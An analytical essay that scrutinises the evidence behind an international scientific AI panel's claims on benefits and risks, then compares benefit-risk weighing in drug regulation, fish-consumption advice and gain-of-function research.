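The panel writes that an AI assistant in a national health app demonstrated 93% accuracy "on first-line patient triage" (deciding how urgently each patient needs care and who should provide it), against 85% for a comparable foreign system. The panel's only reference for this is a trade magazine article, Scientific Computing World's *SberHealth’s GigaChat-powered AI health assistant displays high diagnostic accuracy in tests*. The line under the headline begins "SBER claims", attributing the figures to Sber, the Russian banking and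 technology group that runs the app, but the panel leaves out this attribution.

*GigaChat AI assistant achieves 93% accuracy in medical diagnoses* (Salmon, 2025) gives a fuller account of the test. The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) tested the assistant on 30 randomly selected cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The assistant received each patient's sex, age and symptoms, then requested test results, scans or specialists' opinions in a simulated conversation. It diagnosed 28 of the 30 cases correctly, with a median of three exchanges. AIRI had developed the assistant with SberMedAI, so it was testing its own product. AIRI called the experiment exploratory and proposed a larger one.

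Medical journals publish cases that doctors can learn from, and the assistant's successes included diagnosing Whipple disease, a rare bacterial infection. People who open a health app mostly have ordinary complaints, and the worst mistake would be to tell someone having a heart attack to rest. Solving rare cases is impressive, but the test did not measure triage, so the results do not show how often the assistant would make that mistake. According to Salmon, people had already used the assistant more than 160,000 times in the app. A study of what happened to those people would be much better evidence.

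With only 30 cases, the comparison with the foreign system is also weak. A system that is right 85% of the time would, by luck, get at least 28 out of 30 correct in about 15% of such tests. The foreign system is probably Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, because AIRI used a similar method. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the paper on MAI-DxO, compares that system with doctors on 56 test cases. If MAI-DxO is the foreign system, the two figures almost certainly come from different sets of cases, one of which may have been easier.

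Published cases have another problem, which the panel describes elsewhere in its report. A model may have memorised the answers to public tests during training, so its score may not carry over to new questions. To avoid this, Microsoft's researchers ran MAI-DxO on a case on 26 June 2025, the day the journal published it, when no existing model could have trained on the answer. One case proves little, but AIRI could have used the same method for all 30 by waiting for new ones.

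Andrei Neznamov, the panel's member from the Russian Federation, has ties to both organisations. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him at the "AI Research Institute", apparently AIRI, and the Global Digital Forum's *Experts at the GDF in Nizhny Novgorod examined the principles for building trusted AI* describes him as a managing director at Sber. These ties do not show that he proposed the reference or wrote the passage, and the report represents a broad consensus among 40 members. But a reader who knew of them would want an independent test before relying on the figure.

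### Wildlife, laboratories and user numbers

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that AI tools improved the monitoring of conflicts between people and wildlife by 65% and predictive accuracy by 47%. Its source, an article by Ojija and six co-authors in the journal *Science Progress*, does not look like marketing, but the panel does not say what improved by 65%. Rangers might have spotted 65% more elephants near villages, received warnings 65% sooner, or covered 65% more ground. The 47% figure is also ambiguous, because accuracy might have risen from 60% to 88% or, if the panel means percentage points, from 40% to 87%. An official could not use either number to decide whether to buy such a system or to check afterwards whether it had worked.

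In a self-driving laboratory, machines run experiments and software uses the results to choose the next experiment. In its executive summary, the panel says that AI agents in such laboratories have increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold. In the body of the report, it says twice that the laboratories produced more than ten times as much data. Those two passages have different reference numbers, which could make a reader think that two studies agree, but both numbers refer to the same paper by Delgado-Licona and colleagues in *Nature Chemical Engineering*.

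Collecting data faster speeds up discovery only as much as it shortens the whole project. Suppose a team spends four months measuring possible battery materials and eight months making and testing the best ones. If it collects the measurements ten times as fast, the first stage takes 12 days, but the whole project still takes more than eight months, so discovery is only about 1.4 times as fast. The paper's title also credits "flow-driven data intensification", which suggests that much of the gain came from how chemicals move through the equipment and not from better AI.

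The panel's summary is sometimes more cautious than the body of its report. In the body, the panel says that AI "can" cut the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some settings, but in the summary it says only that AI "may have" done so. This caution is sensible because the source is a study in the *Journal of Dentistry*. The exaggerated tenfold claim looks more like an error in shortening a long text than a deliberate effort to promote AI, though anybody selling laboratory robots could still use it to promote them.

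Company claims have a clearer influence on the panel's account of how many people use AI. The panel writes that worldwide adoption "has scaled rapidly" in the same paragraph as its warning about "AI washing", and cites a communication that OpenAI issued alongside a US$110 billion funding round. In a footnote, the panel explains that OpenAI reports almost one billion weekly users of ChatGPT, that other companies report hundreds of millions, and that nobody publishes a comparable total. In the executive summary, the panel turns this into an unqualified statement that over a billion people use conversational AI every week.

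The statement may well be true. But many people use more than one chatbot, so adding up the companies' figures would count some people more than once, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to impress investors. Even an accurate count of users would not show how much they benefit.

### Whether claims about risks are more reliable

One reply to the argument about promotion is that people also exaggerate and promote claims about risks. Security companies gain customers when people fear attacks, campaign groups gain donors when people are worried, and researchers may find it easier to win grants to study catastrophic risks than minor ones. If the possibility of promotion justified leaving out benefits, it would also justify leaving out many risks.

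The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that researchers identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, and that 30 of those countries held elections during that period or planned them for 2024. The researchers worked for Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about security threats, but the panel names the company only in its reference list. The title of the company's report refers to deepfakes and election disinformation, so its researchers may have looked hardest in countries with elections.

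The figure is hardly alarming. It amounts to about two deepfakes per country in a year, and it does not measure how many people saw them or changed their vote because of them. A company trying to frighten customers could have chosen a more dramatic number. The panel still should have named the company in the text, as it would presumably want to do if a drug company reported how many patients its own drug had cured.

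The second claim is about control over AI. The panel writes that AI developers "are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code". According to the panel, this creates a feedback loop that some forecasters expect to speed up progress, and faster progress makes loss of control more likely. The source is a blog post that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote for Cloud Next, where Google presents its products to business customers. The panel took a figure from one company's promotional post, applied it to developers in general, and used it as evidence of a danger.

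The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much AI research has sped up, though it is relevant to the feedback loop. Programmers may spend more time checking the code, or may produce code they would not have bothered to write by hand. A laboratory could generate most of its code with AI and still wait weeks for an experiment to finish.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case because the same facts serve as both a warning and an advertisement. The panel reports that advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in video software, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Buyers want a model that finds flaws everyone else has missed, and governments fear it for the same reason. Apart from Mozilla's account of Firefox, the panel's sources on Mythos are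 Anthropic's own publications. Mozilla's figures make the general claim more credible, though Mozilla had early access to the model and worked with Anthropic.

Some weak evidence on risks has nothing to do with selling products. The panel writes that the concentration of computing and data in a few firms creates a risk of authoritarianism. It cites *Technofascism*, an article by panel member Mark Coeckelbergh, and *Technofeudalism*, a book by the economist Yanis Varoufakis. The concern may be right, and philosophers and economists can contribute a great deal to understanding it. But these references probably offer arguments rather than measurements, and the panel does not distinguish between the two.

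These examples weaken the case for a risk-only report. Much of what experts know about AI's dangers depends on what models can do, and developers are often the first to report those capabilities. A report that left out every benefit would still have to deal with claims like Pichai's and Anthropic's. It might even handle them less carefully, because readers are used to distrusting a company that praises its product but may assume that a company has no reason to exaggerate its product's dangers.

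Companies that sell AI have much more money than campaign groups or most security firms, and their products give them data that nobody else has. Experts who write about benefits will therefore probably encounter more promotional material than experts who write about bias or surveillance. Experts need stricter checks on subjects where vested interests are strongest, whether the claims concern benefits or harms.

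### What good evidence of a benefit looks like

The mathematics trial in Türkiye shows how much the choice of measurement matters. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to practise without AI, with an ordinary chatbot or with the safeguarded tutor. If students had chosen for themselves, keener ones might have picked the AI and made it look better than it was.

The practice results, gains of 48% with the chatbot and 127% with the tutor, would make an excellent and truthful advertisement. If students without AI solved 30 out of 100 problems, students with the chatbot would solve about 44 and students with the tutor about 68. But a student who copies an answer from a chatbot also solves the problem, so better practice results don't necessarily mean that students learned more.

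The later assessment tested learning more directly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the chatbot group's weak results there suggest an "illusion of competence", in which practice scores rise without lasting learning. It also writes that the safeguarded tutor "reduced the negative effects", a much smaller claim than a 127% improvement, since students could still be no better off than if they had worked alone. The panel gives exact figures for both practice gains, the part of the result that matters least, but none for the later loss.

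A 2024 version of the paper was titled *Generative AI can harm learning*, but the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 is titled *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. The newer title represents the safeguarded tutor more fairly. A minister might have banned AI from schools after seeing only the first title, or bought chatbots for every classroom after seeing only the practice results.

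The panel's report gives half a sentence to early disease screening, although the trial it cites there, by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet*, is some of the best evidence in the report. The randomised trial drew its participants from the general population and compared AI-supported breast cancer screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. It also counted interval cancers, which doctors find after a clear screening result and before the next appointment.

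That is a good outcome to measure, because some of the extra tumours a system finds might never have made anyone ill. If fewer women develop cancer soon after a clear result, the screening has probably caught something that mattered. The panel gives no figures from this trial but gives two for Sber's test on 30 journal cases, so an official who judged the evidence by the figures provided would trust the wrong system.

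Good trials also measure results instead of asking people for their impressions. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran the 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it was making them faster. AI tools have changed a lot since then, so that figure is not a reliable guide to what a programmer would gain today. The trial still shows why measurement matters, because a company that only surveyed the same programmers could have reported a benefit based on sincere answers.

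Even a careful study may stop too early. A programmer who writes more code has not necessarily finished more software, and finished software is of little use if nobody wants it. To show a benefit to the public, researchers would have to follow the work from the code to the released product and then to its users. Each step takes longer and costs more to study than the one before, so companies are likely to publish mostly figures on the first step.

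### Why growth forecasts differ so much

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ by an order of magnitude. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that over ten years AI will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.71%. In the middle of the range, forecasters expect gross domestic product (GDP), an economy's total output, to be 5–7% higher after ten years.

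Modest differences in assumptions can produce a gap of this size. A simple estimate multiplies the share of work that AI changes by the average saving on that work:

gain in productivity ≈ share of work affected × average saving

Suppose one economist thinks that AI will affect 5% of all work within ten years and make that work 15% cheaper. The forecast gain is 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%. Another thinks that AI will affect 25% of work and make it 30% cheaper, which gives 7.5%. Both sets of assumptions are invented and neither is absurd, but the second forecast is ten times the first.

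The economists also make different assumptions about what happens next. Cheaper contract drafting may not speed up a sale if the buyer still waits two months for a court or a bank. Such bottlenecks limit growth even when AI is very capable. The simple formula also leaves out new products, which could raise growth, and slow adoption, which could delay it.

Some of the gap comes from comparing different quantities. GDP can grow by more than productivity, because firms that expect higher returns also invest in more buildings and machines. The panel's footnote on the middle range cites only Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, which forecast a 7% rise in global GDP and an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for a decade. An extra 1.5 points a year compounds to about 16% over ten years, so the two figures must refer to different places or rest on different assumptions, but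 the panel doesn't explain the difference.

There is a similar problem with how the panel reports a survey by Karger and colleagues of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and expert forecasters. In the main text, the panel gives their median estimate that AI will add roughly 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030. In a footnote, it describes the same 1.2% as the economists' median for productivity growth, with no mention of AI's share. If 1.2% is total growth, and productivity would have grown by, for instance, 0.9% a year without AI, AI's contribution would be only 0.3 percentage points.

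The most extreme figure, a roughly tenfold rise in output, comes from a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines can eventually do all work. In the same scenario, wages fall sharply once machines do about 80% of tasks, and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. The panel reports these losses along with the rise in output, which could easily be quoted alone as a benefit.

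Promotion does not explain most of this range. Academic economists produced both the lowest and the highest figures, although a bank may have reasons to be optimistic about an industry in which its clients invest. In the survey, most of the disagreement was between experts considering the same scenario for AI progress, so it was mainly about how the economy would respond. A panel that removed every forecast with a commercial source would still have to report a very wide range.

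### Which safeguards would have worked

Experts could refuse to use any figure that comes only from a company with something to sell. That rule would have excluded Sber's 93% and Pichai's 75%, but also some of the most important warnings, including the tests in which AI companies could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Until outsiders have better access, an assessment of new models that followed this rule would contain very little.

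Disclosure loses less information. The UN General Assembly requires the panel's members to disclose conflicts of interest, starting at nomination and continuing after appointment. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the United Kingdom called trust in the panel's independence essential to its legitimacy. Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, though its concern may have been unrelated to companies.

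Excluding everybody with a connection to industry would be impractical, because such people know things about AI that few outsiders do. According to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*, the panel's members include Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. But the preliminary report lists members only by name and country, so readers cannot tell which of them work for a developer. A declaration of interests in the report would easily fix this.

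Interests outside business deserve the same treatment. The panel writes of "studies" in Kenya showing that AI support for health workers improved outcomes, but it cites only one paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed. The paper's first author is Bilal Mateen, a member of the panel and the chief AI officer of PATH, a non-profit health organisation. He may be the best person to assess the subject, and experts in a small field will often have to cite themselves. Readers would still want to know about his connection to the paper and its lack of peer review.

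Disclosure would not catch every error, however. The table compares three safeguards on five of the panel's claims.

| Claim | Excluding company-only evidence | Naming who produced the figure | Checking the wording against the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant was 93% accurate at triage | Would remove it | Would warn readers, but not that the test was about something else | Would correct it |
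| AI improved wildlife monitoring by 65% | No effect | No effect | Would help, if the source says what improved |
| Self-driving laboratories discover materials ten times as fast | No effect | No effect | Would correct it |
| Over a billion people use conversational AI weekly | Would remove it | Would warn readers | Would show that nobody publishes a comparable total |
| AI developers use AI to write 75% of new code | Would remove it | Would warn readers | Would limit the claim to Google |

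Checking the wording is the most tedious safeguard, but it is the only one that helps with all five. Someone who did not write the passage has to open each source and check who measured what, in how many cases, and compared with what. The panel's members had about three months and 386 references, so they could not have checked everything this way, but they could have checked the figures in the executive summary, which ministers are most likely to read and companies are most likely to quote.

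Confidence grades would help readers tell strong evidence from weak. The IPCC attaches levels of confidence to its main findings, and an AI panel could rate the *Lancet* trial as strong evidence and Sber's test as weak. But grades only work if the experts have described the evidence correctly, and a high grade on "ten times as fast" would have made that mistake worse.

Each of these safeguards also applies to claims about risks. Three of the five claims in the table are about benefits, one is about use, and one appears in the panel's report as a sign of danger. Experts who lack the time to check claims about benefits will also lack the time to check those about risks, and they would do better to publish fewer figures on both subjects than to drop one.

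## Benefits lost through caution, and whether they can be weighed against risks

The best argument for a joint account concerns the people whom a technology would have helped. If a government delays an AI system that would have caught cancers early, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived. They have lost a forgone benefit, one that people miss because somebody delays, restricts or does not use a technology. A risk-only report need not mention them. The argument goes as follows:

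1. Governments choose between options, such as allowing a system now, allowing it with restrictions, or waiting.
2. Restrictions have costs, including forgone benefits.
3. A forgone benefit can be as serious as a harm.
4. A report on risks alone therefore misleads governments about their options, because the most restrictive option will tend to look best.

Restrictions often forfeit some benefits, but it is easy to overestimate the loss. The safeguarded mathematics tutor in Türkiye, for instance, helped students more than the ordinary chatbot did. People also find substitutes. Suppose an AI system would find 100 extra tumours, and a hospital without it pays for a second radiologist, who finds 70 of them. The benefit lost is then the detection of the other 30 tumours, plus the radiologist's salary.

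The claim that a forgone benefit can be as serious as a harm is more controversial. A woman who goes blind because a screening system arrived late loses as much as one whose disease the system missed. But many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, especially if the victims never agreed to the risk. A delayed benefit may also still arrive, although too late for some. These are good reasons for a government to give forgone benefits less weight, but not for experts to leave them out, because the government has to know about a loss before it can decide how much weight to give it.

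Advice about eating fish shows that the problem is real. Fish contains nutrients that help a baby's brain develop, but also mercury, which can damage it. In 2004 two US agencies advised pregnant women to eat up to 340 grams of fish a week and to avoid four species with high mercury levels. Experts later convened by the UN's food and health agencies wrote that it was unclear whether such advice reduced the risk to the population or increased it by leading people to eat less fish or none (FAO/WHO, 2011). They also cited a British study that estimated that the nutrients lost by limiting seafood mattered more than the contaminants avoided.

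The argument's conclusion is still too broad. A report on risks need not mislead readers who already know the benefits, just as a list of side effects does not mislead a patient who knows what the medicine is for. It does mislead when experts use it to compare safeguards only by how much risk each removes. The argument applies most strongly to chapters on risk management, such as the part of the latest Safety Report that gives figures for the dangers of biological AI tools but none for the benefits that would be lost by restricting them. It gives less reason to describe benefits that no likely restriction would affect.

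### The drug regulator's two errors

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. For example, a longer trial will reveal more of the rare side effects, but patients have to wait longer for the drug.

Approving a bad drug is an easier mistake to notice than delaying a good one. People injured by a bad drug can often name it and may sue, while a patient who dies waiting for a good drug may never have heard of it. A regulator who wants to avoid blame therefore has more reason to fear approving a bad drug, even if delays kill more people. A report that covers only AI's risks could encourage the same bias towards caution in ministers, although AI companies can complain loudly about delays in a way that those patients cannot.

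The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to consider both the error of approving a harmful drug and the error of withholding a beneficial one. FDA explains in its guidance for drug companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), that all drugs can have adverse effects, so showing that a drug is safe means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. A law passed in 2012 requires FDA to use a structured framework for this judgement. FDA says on its web page *Enhancing Benefit-Risk Assessment in Regulatory Decision-Making* that the framework is meant to improve clarity, transparency and consistency.

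The framework has four parts. For each part, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. The table applies the framework to an imaginary AI tool that helps emergency doctors decide which patients with chest pain need immediate treatment.

| Part of the framework | What FDA considers | Questions about the chest pain tool |
|---|---|---|
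| Analysis of condition | How serious the disease is, and for whom | How many of these patients are having a heart attack? |
| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work, and whom they fail | How many heart attacks do doctors already catch without the tool? |
| Benefit | How large, certain and lasting the effect is, and whether it matters to patients | Do more patients survive, or do doctors only order more tests? |
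| Risk and risk management | How severe and likely the harms are, and whether anyone can prevent them | How many patients does the tool wrongly send home, and would a second check catch them? |

The reviewers then write an overall conclusion. FDA calls the approach "structured, qualitative", and it has no formula for putting harms as different as a heart attack and a headache on one scale. *‘Regulatory Risk’*, from the trade publication Citeline, describes weighing risks against benefits as "inherently subjective". The framework adds a written record of the reasoning, so that a doctor or company who disagrees can see which part they dispute. *US FDA's Benefit/Risk Framework Gets High Marks But Could Be Improved*, also from Citeline, reports that a consultant's review found the summaries explained FDA's decisions well but were hard to find.

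The FDA accepts more risk and more uncertainty with a drug for a serious disease that has no other treatment than with a preventive medicine, which healthy people may take. For a rare disease, it may accept a smaller trial because there are too few patients for a large one.

FDA can also approve a drug with limits, such as only for the patients who gain most from it, at a lower dose, or with a requirement for further studies. If it can't tell in advance who will benefit, it may refuse a drug that some patients would willingly take, because the drug would do more harm than good in the group as a whole. In some cases it also counts harm to people other than the patient, such as the risk that someone else will misuse an opioid painkiller.

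Scientists who advise governments on AI could use the four parts of FDA's framework and leave the final judgement to politicians. The parts would be hard to fill in for a general-purpose model, however, because it has many uses, whereas FDA judges a drug for a stated use, usually with clinical trials of that use. Experts could apply the framework to particular uses of the model, but they would still have to assess separately the risks that come from the model as a whole.

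### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that releasing the chest pain tool now would cause 40 serious harms over the next year, because doctors who trusted it would send home some patients who needed treatment. It would also prevent 100 by catching heart attacks that doctors would have missed. Delaying the release for a year would avoid the 40 harms but allow the 100.

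An official who sees only the risks will prefer to delay the tool, because delay avoids 40 harms. If the official also sees the benefits, they will prefer to release it, because patients would suffer 60 fewer harms overall. This assumes that all the harms are equally serious and that causing a harm is no worse than failing to prevent one.

Now suppose that the tool might prevent anywhere from 30 to 300 harms. Release could then be anywhere from 10 harms worse than delay to 260 harms better, so the official doesn't know which option is better. Release is better if the tool prevents more than 40 harms, and the chance of that is about 96% if every number from 30 to 300 is equally likely. But experts who give a range often cannot say how likely each part of it is.

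Finally, suppose that releasing the tool means releasing the general-purpose model behind it, which criminals could use in a catastrophic attack. The chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000, it would cause 10 million serious harms, and a year's delay would remove the danger. The expected number of harms from release is then 1,000, much more than the tool could prevent even at the top of the range, so delay is now better whatever the benefit turns out to be.

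| Assumptions | Release now, compared with a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Only harms count | 40 harms worse |
| The tool prevents 100 harms | 60 better |
| The tool prevents 30 to 300 harms | From 10 worse to 260 better |
| There is also a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, which delay removes | From 1,010 to 740 worse |
| The chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and delay removes it | From 110 worse to 160 better |
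| The chance is 1 in 10,000, but delay removes only a tenth of it | From 110 worse to 160 better |

The last two rows show how much the case for delay depends on the estimated chance of catastrophe. Delay is better across the whole range only if it removes a chance of catastrophe greater than about 1 in 38,000. Nobody could measure a probability that small by observation, so two competent experts might put it at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 and give the official opposite advice. More research on how many heart attacks the tool catches would not settle their disagreement.

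Besides the size of the danger, the official needs to know how much of it a delay would remove. If criminals would be just as able to misuse the model next year, waiting would not make a catastrophe less likely, and only the ordinary harms and benefits would matter to the decision.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a theoretical paper on the pace of AI development, has a formula for a related case, in which a laboratory pauses development and later resumes exactly where it left off. During the pause, existing systems still pose some danger each month, *w*. Safety research meanwhile adds knowledge at a monthly rate *m*, which reduces the danger that lies ahead, *A*. The net saving from each month of a short pause is

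*mA* − *w*

Suppose that the danger ahead is 10% and that existing systems add 0.1 percentage points a month. If research removes 1/50 of the danger ahead each month, pausing reduces the overall danger by about 0.1 points a month. If research removes only 1/200, pausing increases the danger by 0.05 points a month. Without research progress, a pause only prolongs people's exposure to the danger from existing systems. An official considering a delay should therefore ask what researchers will learn in the meantime. The paper's formula does not supply the values of *m*, *A* and *w*, which are very uncertain for real AI systems.

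A third option might be better than either release or delay. If the developer can offer the tool to hospitals without giving anyone else access to the model, patients could get most of the benefit with a fraction of the risk. An official who saw only the total for each of the two original options might never think of this one.

### Eating fish

The FAO/WHO experts had a much easier job than anyone assessing AI. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, had asked for a comparison of the benefits and risks of eating fish because the public was increasingly worried about contaminants. Seventeen experts met in Rome in January 2010 and considered two contaminants, methylmercury (the form of mercury that builds up in fish) and dioxins (a group of industrial pollutants).

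They looked for outcomes that both the nutrients and the contaminants affect. For pregnant women they chose the child's IQ, which methylmercury lowers and the omega-3 fatty acid DHA appears to raise. For adults in general they compared the cancer deaths that dioxins might cause with the deaths from heart disease that omega-3 fats prevent. This largely avoided having to add up different kinds of good and harm.

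FAO/WHO calculated the effect on IQ with two formulas:

IQ points lost = mercury × (100 × servings ÷ 7) ÷ 60 × 9.3 × 0.18

IQ points gained = omega-3 × (100 × servings ÷ 7) × 0.67 × 0.04

Mercury is measured in micrograms per gram of fish, omega-3 in milligrams per gram, and fish intake in 100-gram servings a week. The mother weighs 60 kg, and the factor 9.3 converts her daily dose of mercury into the amount found in her hair. Each unit of mercury in her hair lowers the child's IQ by 0.18 points on the central estimate, or 0.7 on a pessimistic one. About 67% of the omega-3 is DHA, and each milligram of DHA a day adds 0.04 points. The experts capped the gain at 5.8 points, the largest difference found in any of their studies.

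The table shows their results for a mother who eats two servings a week. The figures for each species are those for its class of fish, and the net effects are calculated from the other two columns.

| Fish | IQ points lost (central, pessimistic) | IQ points gained | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed Atlantic salmon | 0.04, 0.2 | 5.8 | Gain of 5.6 to 5.8 |
| Albacore tuna | 0.2, 0.9 | 4.2 | Gain of 3.3 to 4.0 |
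| Swordfish | 1.2, 4.7 | 4.2 | From a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.0 |

The experts could not say for sure whether eating swordfish does good or harm, so its benefit is uncertain, like that of the chest pain tool. For most other fish, the answer was clear even on the pessimistic estimate. The experts found a similar pattern for deaths. They estimated that, per million people, eating two servings a week of oily fish with a moderate amount of dioxins would prevent 39,800 deaths from heart disease over 70 years and cause at most 1,200 from cancer.

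These figures are uncertain. The gain of 0.04 IQ points per milligram comes from observational studies, which compared the children of mothers who ate different amounts of fish. A pooled analysis of eight randomised trials in which mothers took DHA supplements found a gain only about a thirtieth as large. At that rate, two servings of albacore tuna would add about 0.14 points, less than the central estimate of the loss. The experts preferred the observational studies because nearly all the trials had tested supplements only during breastfeeding, after the important months of pregnancy. That choice is reasonable, but mothers who eat more fish may differ in other ways that help their children, and the experts accepted that their figure could be too high. They thought it could also be much too low, because people report their diets inaccurately.

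A more direct method is to measure the overall outcome, without adding up benefits and subtracting risks. Researchers who follow fish eaters and non-eaters can observe the combined effect of nutrients and contaminants, including any that nobody has thought of. FAO/WHO point out that much of the evidence on benefits was already of this kind. The same method works for some uses of AI. If a trial randomly assigned hospitals to use the chest pain tool and then counted deaths, the count would reflect both the heart attacks the tool catches and those it misses.

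Critics thought the experts were too positive about fish. *Benefits vs. risks of fish consumption*, an article from the scientific society AOCS, quotes Michael Bender of the Mercury Policy Project, who said the experts "failed to address exposure concerns" about fish with higher mercury levels. This criticism is only partly fair. The experts' tables include such fish and show when eating them could do net harm, but their recommendations emphasise the benefits and don't name any species to avoid. A government that read only the recommendations would not learn that swordfish might be a bad choice during pregnancy.

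A second group of 21 experts met in October 2023 to update the work. Their summary, FAO/WHO (2023), reports strong evidence that eating fish is beneficial in pregnancy, childhood and adulthood. Higher exposure to dioxins was consistently associated with poorer semen quality, but the experts could not reach a firm conclusion about dioxins from fish because most of the evidence came from people with unusually high exposure. They also left out several other contaminants. They asked for regional and national assessments rather than a single global one, since the balance depends on which fish people eat, how contaminated it is and what else they eat.

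Poorer semen quality and fewer heart attacks have no obvious common unit, so the full report, *Joint FAO/WHO Expert Consultation on the Risks and Benefits of Fish Consumption* (2024), also discusses composite measures such as the disability-adjusted life year. This measure counts years of life lost to early death and adds a fraction of each year lived with an illness. Somebody has to decide what fraction a year of infertility should count for, a value judgement that was not needed when comparing IQ points.

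### Gain-of-function research

Weighing benefits against risks went less smoothly for gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses and other organisms to give them new properties. The research may help people prepare for a pandemic, but an accident could start one. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some of this research while it considered the risks and benefits, according to the minutes of a January 2016 meeting of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2016).

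The National Institutes of Health commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess both the risks and the benefits. It also commissioned a separate ethical analysis (NSABB draft report, 2016), which kept questions of value somewhat apart from questions of fact. Gryphon's eight-month study had three parts, which a progress update by Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015) calls a "quantitative" assessment of accidents, a "semi-quantitative" assessment of deliberate misuse, and a "benefit assessment". Gryphon described the benefits mainly in words.

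The risks of an experiment are easier to quantify than its benefits. Researchers can estimate how often accidents happen and how far an infection might spread. The immediate benefit is knowledge, and nobody can count the lives that knowledge will save before knowing how other people will use it. But a reader who sees numbers for the risks and prose for the benefits cannot subtract one from the other, and may assume that the evidence for the risks is better.

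The numbers were shaky too. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, examined the chapter on accidents in a draft of about a thousand pages. He wrote that he had less than a month to comment and could not cover the rest. Klotz, a scientist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, made several criticisms:

- Gryphon knew of no infections acquired in about 100 relevant laboratories over 20 years, so its estimate of how often accidents would cause a pandemic rested on an assumption that three had gone unnoticed. Klotz called this a guess, and probably too low.
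- The chapter often gave no source for its data, so readers could not judge how good they were.
- Gryphon left out official records of accidents in laboratories working with other dangerous organisms.
- It expressed risks as "return periods", such as one pandemic every 750 to 5,000 years. A long period sounds safe, but it leaves out how many people would die.

Klotz then did his own calculation for research on one kind of altered flu virus, mostly using Gryphon's figures. He put the chance that ten laboratories would start a pandemic within ten years at 1.8 in 100,000. Multiplying that by 90 million deaths gives about 1,640 expected deaths, or 16.4 per laboratory per year. He thought Gryphon had included an unnecessary step in the path from an infected researcher to a pandemic. Without that step, his estimate would be 820 deaths per laboratory per year. His figure for how many infected people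 would die was also uncertain by a factor of at least ten either way.

Klotz was right that return periods are confusing, and he miscalculates one in his own commentary. He converts the chance of 1.8 in 100,000 into one pandemic every 55,600 years, but that chance covers ten years of research, so the correct figure is about 556,000 years.

Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study it expected to kill 16 people a year, and he called for a ban on making and studying the altered virus. His calculation leaves out benefits, and a defender of the research could reply that a better vaccine might save many more people. Klotz's best answer is that scientists could investigate the same questions in safer ways. If he is right, a ban would give up only what the dangerous method adds to the safer ones, which may be very little. The FDA considers existing treatments for the same reason when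 it evaluates a new drug.

Gryphon's study mainly compared risks. Casagrande (2016) told the board that the study's purpose was to determine how risk changes when scientists study altered viruses instead of natural ones. This was sensible, because errors that affect both kinds of work equally have less effect on a comparison than on an absolute estimate. But a relative risk is also harder to weigh against a benefit. An official who knows only that an experiment is five times as risky as ordinary research can't work out how many lives it would have to save to justify the risk.

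At the same meeting, the organisers asked participants whether the assessments had over- or understated any risks or benefits, according to NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016). The mixture of numbers and prose made this hard to answer. Even so, officials could consider both risks and benefits, and critics could inspect and challenge the method. A risk-only study would have left out what the research was for.

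### Whether AI meets the conditions for weighing

Weighing benefits against risks worked better for fish than for gain-of-function research for three reasons. The experts could measure both in the same unit, such as IQ points. The evidence for each was comparable, since most of the studies on both sides were of people. And the same people bore the harm and received the benefit, because anyone who eats the fish gets both the omega-3 and the mercury, as does the unborn child of a pregnant woman who eats it. The table compares the cases.

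| Case | Shared measure | Comparable evidence | Same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating fish | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| A new drug | Partly | Usually, from the same trials | Mostly, with exceptions such as opioids |
| Gain-of-function research | No | No | No, because a pandemic could kill people anywhere |
| An AI tool for one medical task | Often | Yes, if someone runs a good trial | Mostly |
| A general-purpose AI model | Rarely | Rarely | Often not |

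Benefits can still be weighed against risks when a condition is not met, just as governments weigh different kinds of things whenever they set a budget. But the answer then depends more on the values of whoever does the weighing and less on the evidence.

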